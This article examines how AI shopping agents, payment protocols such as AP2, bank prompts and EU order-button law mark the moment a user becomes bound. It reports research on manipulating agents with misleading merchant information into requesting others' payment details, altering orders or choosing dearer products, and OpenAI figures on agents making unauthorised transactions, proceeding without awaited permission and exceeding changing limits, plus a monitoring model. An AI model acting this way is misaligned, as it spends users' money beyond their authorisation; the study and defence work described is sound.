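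To rate a threat, the researchers averaged a standard severity score for software vulnerabilities with a score for ten features of AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use, then reduced the result by 3%. The threshold for a high rating is 7.0. In the paper's worked example, the threat of misleading information before signing scored 7.2. If the agent features had scored half a point lower, the result would have been 6.9, or medium, so the exact number of high threats means little.

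One rater set the original severity scores, but eight independent participants applied the same method to a sample of 25 threats and reached the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. An automated tool that uses a different method to find threats found 32 of the 48 on the list, at least in part, and none that the list lacked. Two outside reviewers judged the other 16, and the final verdict was that all of them were valid and distinct.

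No complete public AP2 deployment was available, so the researchers built their own testbed and demonstrated all eight high-rated threats there. The tests show that the failures are possible when a system has particular weaknesses, such as a payment firm mixing up its clients' records, but not how many companies have those weaknesses. The ratings assume that no company has taken protective measures.

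The study provides even less evidence about losses. It did not measure whether the failures would get past card networks and issuers, whose fraud checks or spending limits might stop some of the payments. Gemini began buying through AP2 only in November 2026, three months after the study. The eight high ratings can help a developer decide what to fix first, but nobody can calculate an expected loss per purchase from them.

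### Tying the agent's choice to the signed order

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, September 2026) measured how misleading merchant information affects Google's sample code for AP2. Agents requested another person's payment details in 90% of trials, built orders that differed from the shop's listing in 56%, and chose the more expensive of two suitable products in 73.3%.

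These rates are probably higher than a typical shop would achieve, because the researchers refined the wording before the final measurements and used small Gemini models, which the sample code uses by default or is due to adopt. Across 17 Google models, the more expensive product was chosen in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose it in 41.1% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2%, so a better model can remove most of this problem. But a bank or merchant that receives a mandate can't choose the model that prepared it.

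Their proposed repair, called A-VIP, adds three checks outside the language model:

- **Payment details:** The agent can no longer name the account it wants to use. It receives a single-use token that works only for the logged-in user, one order and one merchant.
- **Order:** The software keeps a copy of the listing that the agent displayed. It refuses an order with an item or price that doesn't match the listing, a larger quantity than the user requested, or a total that doesn't add up. It also refuses payment to anyone but the merchant that displayed the product.
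- **Choice:** If the agent picks a dearer product than the cheapest one that meets the request, the software asks the user to confirm, unless the user has set a budget.

The order check caught all seven kinds of altered order in the tests. It also accepted all 68 orders in which misleading information had steered the agent to a more expensive product, because each order matched the listing. The price rule then referred all 68 to the user.

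The rule also asks some users for confirmation unnecessarily. In a test of 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, the software asked for confirmation in all 16 cases without a budget and in none of the eight with one. The rule adds only about 20 milliseconds of computing time per purchase and needs no extra call to a language model.

Louck and colleagues seem to overstate the protection when they write that setting a budget removes the unnecessary questions and keeps the protection intact. If the user allows up to 120 euros, misleading information could move the agent from a suitable pair of boots at 80 euros to one at 115. If the budget counts as approval for the extra spending, nobody asks the user about it.

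The repair also can't detect a bad choice that costs no more than a good one. Boots in size 41 usually cost the same as boots in size 43, so an order for the wrong size passes if the listing includes both. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the price rule misses a product promoted at the lowest price and an accessory sold as part of a single item. When the rule does trigger a question, it helps only if the user reads it, and experiments on approval prompts suggest that users often don't.

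Adoption would take work too. The quantity and budget checks compare the order with a signed request, which version 0.2 lacks when the user is present. The token for payment details also requires changes at the credential provider and the merchant's payment processor. Louck and colleagues aimed to avoid re-enrolling merchants, but their rollout plan includes an onboarding step for each one.

AP2's existing limits can block some manipulated purchases when the agent fills them in. Louck and colleagues applied the limits on payees and amounts to manipulated purchases by 27 models. The payee list stopped all 634 payments redirected to someone else, and a maximum set at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated charges. Neither limit stopped any of the 597 orders in which an extra item left the total unchanged. The researchers did not apply AP2's item list, which should catch an extra item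 on a separate line.

### Was a mandate ever meant to prove wishes?

A defender of AP2 could answer that a signature on paper doesn't prove the signer's wishes either. It shows what the signer agreed to, so that others can rely on the agreement and a court can settle a later dispute. The protocol's documentation partly supports this reading. A primary objective of AP2 is to provide evidence for accountability and liability, and its *Security and Privacy Considerations* aims to limit the damage from a manipulated agent's poor choices, not to rule them out.

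But the documentation also makes a stronger claim. Its principle "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" calls for transactions to rest on proof of intent that nobody can later deny, and AP2 presents this as directly addressing an agent's errors and invented facts. The criticism is fair against that claim, because an agent can put an error into a mandate before the user signs it.

The comparison with paper contracts also has a weakness, because people who sign a contract unread have usually at least chosen the shop and the goods. With an AP2 mandate, the agent may have chosen both and then drafted the document, so the user may have contributed only the first request and the signature.

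Mandates are useful evidence in some disputes and much less useful in others. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants are for shopping agents, calls them strong evidence of the signed facts but says they don't show whether the basket matched the person's request.

In the camera example, the records would contain a properly approved limit of 80 dollars but not the original 50. The merchant could use them to defend the charge, and the user would need the conversation with the agent to contest it. Such records can clarify who should bear a loss while making it harder for a misled user to recover the money.

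The records may also be weak evidence of what the user saw. Aviv and colleagues list gaps that include missing records of how the user gave approval and mandates that name the marketplace but not the actual seller.

Keeping a signed copy of the user's original request, as version 0.1 did, would fill the most obvious gap. However, the copy would prove only what the user said, and would expose more of the user's shopping to whoever handles a dispute. Aviv and colleagues go further and recommend linking the mandate to the relevant information the agent used, or refusing purchases without that link.

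*ADRP*, an individual draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF and not an adopted standard, proposes treating the two kinds of dispute differently. Software could settle disputes that depend only on the signed records, such as a charge above the approved amount. According to the draft, valid cryptographic proof does not necessarily mean that the agent has done what its user asked. For the boots in size 41, someone would have to read the original request and judge whether the purchase matched it.

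## Ten purchases compared: does a checkpoint appear when the user becomes bound?

Only merchants that have adopted a mandate scheme can ask for a signed approval, and most shops still use an ordinary checkout. To test the older checkpoints at these shops, suppose an agent operates the browser on the laptop of a user in France. The card comes from a French issuer, the user has put no shop on a trusted list, and no merchant asks for a mandate. The table shows whether a checkpoint usually appears when the user becomes bound in each of ten purchases, though the seller's terms can change the result.

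| Purchase | When the user becomes bound | Does a payment checkpoint appear? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots for 120 euros at an EU shop, new card | When the shop accepts the order, at the click or days later | Perhaps, after the click, unless the payment passes as low-risk | The amount and the shop's name |
| Coffee for 20 euros at an EU shop, saved card | When the shop accepts the order | Usually not, because of the low amount | Nothing |
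| Boots for 120 dollars at a US shop, saved card | When the shop accepts the order | Usually not | Nothing |
| Free trial, then 12 euros a month | At sign-up, unless the user cancels in time | Normally at sign-up | The seller's name, and the later price if the seller sent it |
| Renewal at 14 euros instead of 12 | When the deadline for cancelling passes | Depends on how the seller processes the payment | The new amount and the seller's name, if it appears |
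| Non-refundable room for 400 euros, payable on arrival | At the booking | Not for the price, but perhaps when the hotel stores the card | The hotel's name, perhaps with an amount of zero |
| Car hire with a 300-euro deposit hold | At the booking, for the hire | Normally, for the deposit | 300 euros and the hire firm's name |
| Boots for 120 euros, buy now, pay later | At the checkout, mainly to the lender | The lender's own check | The instalments, if the lender displays them well |
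| Boots for 120 euros, paid with store credit | When the shop accepts the order | No | Nothing |
| Auction bid of up to 120 euros | At the bid, if nobody bids more | Not at the bid, but perhaps when the winner pays | The final price and the payee's name |

### Similar goods, different prompts

The first three purchases create the same kind of obligation, but the user will probably see a prompt for the first one at most. Saving the card makes little difference by itself, because strong customer authentication (SCA) also applies to a saved card when the customer places the order. The coffee goes through without a prompt because it is cheap. The American boots do too, because SCA may not be mandatory for American shops and few of them use 3-D Secure (3DS). A developer who tests an agent with new cards at European shops could see many prompts and wrongly conclude that the agent can rely on them.

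A purchase with store credit involves no outside issuer. PSD2 doesn't cover payment instruments that customers can use only in the issuing shop, so it doesn't require anyone to authenticate the user. An agent with access to the user's shop account can spend the whole balance. The loss can't exceed the balance, but no bank can reverse the payment, so the user has to settle any problem with the shop.

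With buy now, pay later, the user typically enters into two contracts at one checkout. A lender pays the shop for, say, a pair of boots, and the user owes the lender three instalments of 40 euros. The lender may ask a new customer for identity details and a code, while a returning customer may only have to log in, which an agent with the saved password can do. SCA becomes relevant if the user pays the first 40 euros by card. Visa lists instalments among its merchant-initiated transactions, so the user may see no prompt for the other two instalments.

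Directive (EU) 2023/2225, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, brings most of these loans under EU consumer credit law. The lender must assess whether the customer can repay. This protects people from debts they can't afford, but it doesn't check whether the order is correct, for example whether the boots are the right size.

### Rooms, deposits and bids

A guest who books a room payable on arrival can commit to it months before paying. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a guest used Booking.com in July 2018 to book four double rooms for the following May. The guest clicked "I'll reserve", entered the names of the party and clicked "complete booking". When the guest did not arrive, the hotel demanded 2,240 euros in cancellation fees, basing its claim on that last click about ten months earlier.

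If a hotel doesn't ask for a card, no bank takes part in the booking, so none can prompt the user. If it takes a card as security, the user gives it permission to charge a fee later, and SCA normally applies to that permission. The prompt may show the hotel's name with an amount of zero, because nothing is due yet. If the hotel later charges the fee, the user gets no prompt. Visa has separate categories of merchant-initiated payment for guests who don't arrive, for delayed charges and for additions to an earlier amount.

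The prompt for a deposit hold is more accurate, but it concerns the smaller commitment. Under Article 75 of PSD2, if the final amount of a card payment is unknown, the issuer may block money only once the payer has agreed to the exact sum to be blocked. A user who leaves a 300-euro deposit for a hire car should therefore see 300 euros and the firm's name, but owes that money only if something goes wrong, such as damage to the car. The hire itself may cost 450 euros, payable at the desk, with a cancellation fee that has applied since the booking. An agent that waited for the bank's prompt would stop only for the deposit, perhaps weeks after committing the user to the hire.

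Auction sites generally treat a bid as a binding offer, so a bid can commit the user before the final price is known. The highest bidder owes that price when the auction ends. If SCA applies to the payment, the prompt shows the correct amount, but a winner who refuses it still owes the money. An agent that bids up to 120 euros on the same boots in two auctions can win both and leave the user owing up to 240 euros, and no payment firm would have seen either bid.

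Under the EU's consumer rights directive, online auction platforms don't count as public auctions, so a winning bidder can usually withdraw within 14 days if the seller is a business, but has no such right if the seller is a private person. An agent bidding for a user would need to know which kind of seller it was dealing with, and the payment prompt doesn't show that.

### Free trials and renewals

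In a free trial, SCA comes at a useful moment, because the user normally authenticates at sign-up, before the first charge. But the prompt can show the price of 12 euros a month only if the seller has sent it to the issuer.

The timing of the withdrawal right makes this worse. In its Sofatutor judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that a consumer who takes a free trial has the right to withdraw only once, provided the seller explained clearly at sign-up that payment would follow (summarised in Fratini and Lo Tauro, 2024, *A ‘conditional payment’ is still a payment*). Suppose an agent signs up for a 30-day trial on 1 March to download one report. The 14-day withdrawal period ends on 15 March, and the first charge comes on 31 March. A user who discovers the subscription on a bank statement can still cancel future months but is too late to withdraw.

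The agent may have read the seller's explanation without passing it on to the user. The seller would argue that informing the agent was enough, and the user would argue that the law protects the consumer's own understanding. The Sofatutor ruling doesn't settle this.

American law also focuses on disclosure. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires online sellers of such trials to disclose the terms clearly and obtain the buyer's express informed consent before charging, but it doesn't prescribe the button's wording.

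A subscription renews without any action by the user or the agent. If the price rises from 12 to 14 euros and the terms allow the increase, the user becomes bound by not cancelling in time. The issuer must ask the user about the extra two euros if the seller set up the payments as a series started by the payer, but not if it set them up as merchant-initiated payments.

Even when the prompt appears, it may come after the cancellation deadline. Refusing then blocks the payment, but the user may still owe the money. Similarly, a payment token limited to 12 euros a month can block a larger charge without necessarily cancelling the debt.

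### What the EU order button marks

Article 8(2) of the consumer rights directive attaches a marker to the order instead of the payment. The trader must show the main features, the total price, the length of the contract and any minimum period for which the consumer is bound. For a subscription, the total price includes the cost per billing period. The consumer is not bound if the trader labels the order button unclearly.

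Recital 39 of the directive gives as the reason that consumers should be able to tell when they take on the obligation to pay, which is almost exactly what a developer needs for an agent. The button doesn't always coincide with that moment, since many shops accept the order later, but it marks the last point where the user can certainly leave without consequences.

In the hotel case, the German court asked whether it could consider the whole booking process or only the words on the button. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided that only the words count, because otherwise consumers would have to infer from the surrounding pages that they were making a binding promise. It added that changing a label is a small burden for traders. It left the German court to decide whether "complete booking" was clear enough. The German court had already doubted this, because in everyday language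 "booking" can mean reserving something free of charge.

In *VT, UR v Conny GmbH* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule to payments that may never fall due. Conny reclaims excess rent for tenants and charges a third of a year's savings, but only if it succeeds. As Fratini and Lo Tauro explain, the court reasoned that consumers need the information while they can still abandon the order, not when the payment becomes due. A tenant whom the rule protects may also choose to keep the contract, which mattered because the landlords, not the tenant, had challenged it.

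The reasoning in the Conny ruling probably covers bids as well, because a bidder agrees to pay on a condition outside the bidder's control: that nobody bids more. A business that sells through an online auction would then need a clearly worded bid button. The ruling doesn't decide that case, and the directive doesn't bind private sellers.

The rule binds traders who sell to consumers, whatever the source of payment. It should therefore cover the 20-euro coffee, the room and the boots bought on credit, and probably the boots bought with store credit. Under EU rules on cross-border contracts, an American shop that directs its sales at French consumers generally can't remove their protection through its own terms. But a French user would struggle to enforce that protection against a small shop in Ohio.

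Traders can also be responsible for button labels they didn't write. Booking.com wrote "complete booking", but the hotel's claim depended on whether that label was lawful. A merchant that sells through a button inside an AI assistant may face the same risk if the assistant's developer mislabels the button.

Unlike a bank's prompt, the button appears on the page before the click, which is an advantage for an agent's developer. Ordinary software could read each label and stop the agent at "order with obligation to pay". However, traders may use any words that are clear enough, in any language, so a list of phrases would miss some of them, as well as the unclear labels. When a label is unclear, the law protects the user from the contract, but the user may have to defend a lawsuit to benefit, as the hotel guest did.

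Orders that software sends directly to a merchant raise a harder question, because there may be no button on the merchant's side. The directive still requires the trader to ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay. A user's approval on the Trusted Surface in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) could serve as that acknowledgement if its wording is clear. It is less obvious how a user who signed limits on Sunday acknowledges an order that the agent places on Wednesday. The guest and the tenant in the two cases placed their own orders.

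### When the agent asks before buying

Developers also train agents to ask their users before they buy. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards for Operator, an early agent that worked in a web browser. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained Operator's successor to ask before finalising any action that affects the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Under that rule, the agent should ask before it reserves a room, places a bid or spends store credit, even though no bank is involved.

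In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. The company calls this an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. Two versions of Operator scored 90.8% and 92.1%. OpenAI reports 100.0% for completing financial transactions, but its results table omits the number of cases. Even if the agent passed 100 out of 100 cases, its true failure rate could still be about 3%.

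More recent figures measure the outcome instead of the question. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. It made the tasks deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each task had a safe solution. It ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, a written instruction that tells the model when to pause for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. These are the rates of unauthorised transactions:

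| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Users get the version with the policy by default. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions by about four fifths for GPT-5.6 Sol but by little more than a third for Astra, which already had a much lower rate without it. With the policy, the newest model still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the tests, hardly fewer than GPT-5.6 Terra. The policy may have removed the cases in which a model recognised a purchase but didn't ask the user. The remaining failures could then be cases in which the model misjudged what the user had authorised.

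These rates and the 100.0% of 2025 come from different tests, so they don't show that agents have become worse. The earlier test checked whether the agent asked before a relevant action. The later one looked for unauthorised results in tasks that OpenAI had designed to produce them, so ordinary shopping should produce fewer. Neither test shows whether the agent's question was good. An agent that asks "Shall I book this room for 400 euros?" has asked, even if it doesn't mention that the booking is non-refundable.

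Asking the user also helps only if the agent waits for the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and OpenAI reproduces its findings. Astra often tried to ask for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated replies. The exercises did not involve shopping, and the model frequently considered that it might be in a simulation. Still, a user who is asleep when the agent asks about a hotel room is much like the absent user in those tests.

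Agents that run for weeks may also exceed their permissions as those permissions change. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own confirmation policy. In one test, a dot received an initial task, several related tasks and a final one, and the limits on what it was allowed to do often changed along the way without an explicit statement. The share of samples containing a moderately severe action beyond those limits was 8.6% with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. If this carries over to shopping, an approval to reorder coffee in March might lead a long-running agent to buy other things in June. But the dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed a permission.

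### Checks that the shopping model does not control

OpenAI has also added checks that don't depend on the model doing the shopping. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules that users can set and a second model that can block an action before dots take it. OpenAI tested the second model on actions that included spending money or entering agreements without sufficient approval. OpenAI's definition of these actions is broader than a bank's, because agreeing to take a room counts even if no money moves. The second model did well overall but less well when it was ambiguous whether the user had authorised the action. With 30 examples per category, a single miss changes a result by more than three percentage points.

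In November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet. According to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI запустила ChatGPT Wallet*, users review the items, total and chosen card before each purchase, then approve it with a face or fingerprint scan on their device. The payment system issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date only after this approval. American Express, Mastercard and Visa helped develop the wallet, which is available first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who use dots.

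This would be a large improvement for a saved card at a US shop, because the user would see the boots as well as the price, and the agent couldn't supply the fingerprint. The wallet protects only payments that go through it. An agent could still place a bid without it, book a room that needs no card, or use a card the user saved with a shop years ago.

### Where the markers overlap and where they fail

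The next table compares the three markers across the same purchases, assuming that the trader labels the order button correctly and the agent follows its confirmation policy.

| Purchase | Payment prompt | EU order button | The agent's own question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card, EU shop | Sometimes, after the click | Yes | Yes |
| Saved card, 20 euros | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Saved card, US shop | Rarely | Only if the shop targets EU consumers | Yes |
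| Free trial | At sign-up, often without the price | Yes | If the agent notices that payment follows |
| Renewal at a higher price | Sometimes, but perhaps too late | No | No |
| Room payable on arrival | Not for the price | Yes | If the agent treats a booking as a purchase |
| Car hire with a deposit | For the deposit | For the hire | If the agent treats a booking as a purchase |
| Buy now, pay later | The lender's check | For the boots | Yes |
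| Store credit | No | Probably | If the agent treats credit as money |
| Auction bid | Only after winning | Probably, if the seller is a trader | If the agent treats a bid as a purchase |

The agent's own question can cover five purchases for which a payment prompt is rare or comes too late: the coffee, the American boots, the room, the store credit and the bid. A payment prompt is more useful when the agent has misunderstood something or isn't involved. If the agent mistakes a deposit for a formality, the bank may still ask. If a shop charges 135 euros after the user has agreed to 120, the agent may not notice, but the bank's prompt shows 135. The bank may also ask about the 14-euro renewal long after the agent has finished. Most importantly, a web page that manipulates the agent can keep it from asking the user, but can't stop an issuer from sending a prompt to the user's banking app.

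The payment checkpoints, including 3DS, fingerprint scans and payment tokens, all need someone to request a payment, a hold or permission for later charges. They work best when the user pays when ordering, and fail when the user orders now and pays later, or pays with something other than money in a bank. AP2's Checkout Mandate is more likely to work for the hotel room because it covers the order. But AP2's ordinary sequence includes a payment, so the hotel's software would have to accept a mandate for a booking made without a payment.

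The order button and the agent's question both depend on someone placing an order. This makes them the better markers of when the user becomes bound by a room booking or a bid, but neither appears when an obligation grows or continues without a new order. Of the ten purchases, only the renewal triggers neither, and the bank's prompt is unreliable there. A delayed charge for a damaged hire car would also trigger neither, as would a cancellation fee that rises from 10% to 50% of the price a week before arrival.

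When a fee rises or a trial ends, no outside party has a reason to ask the user anything. The agent that made the booking has seen these dates on the seller's page, so its software could store them and contact the user two days beforehand. The language model would have to copy the dates correctly, but it wouldn't have to judge at the time of the reminder whether the user still wants the purchase.
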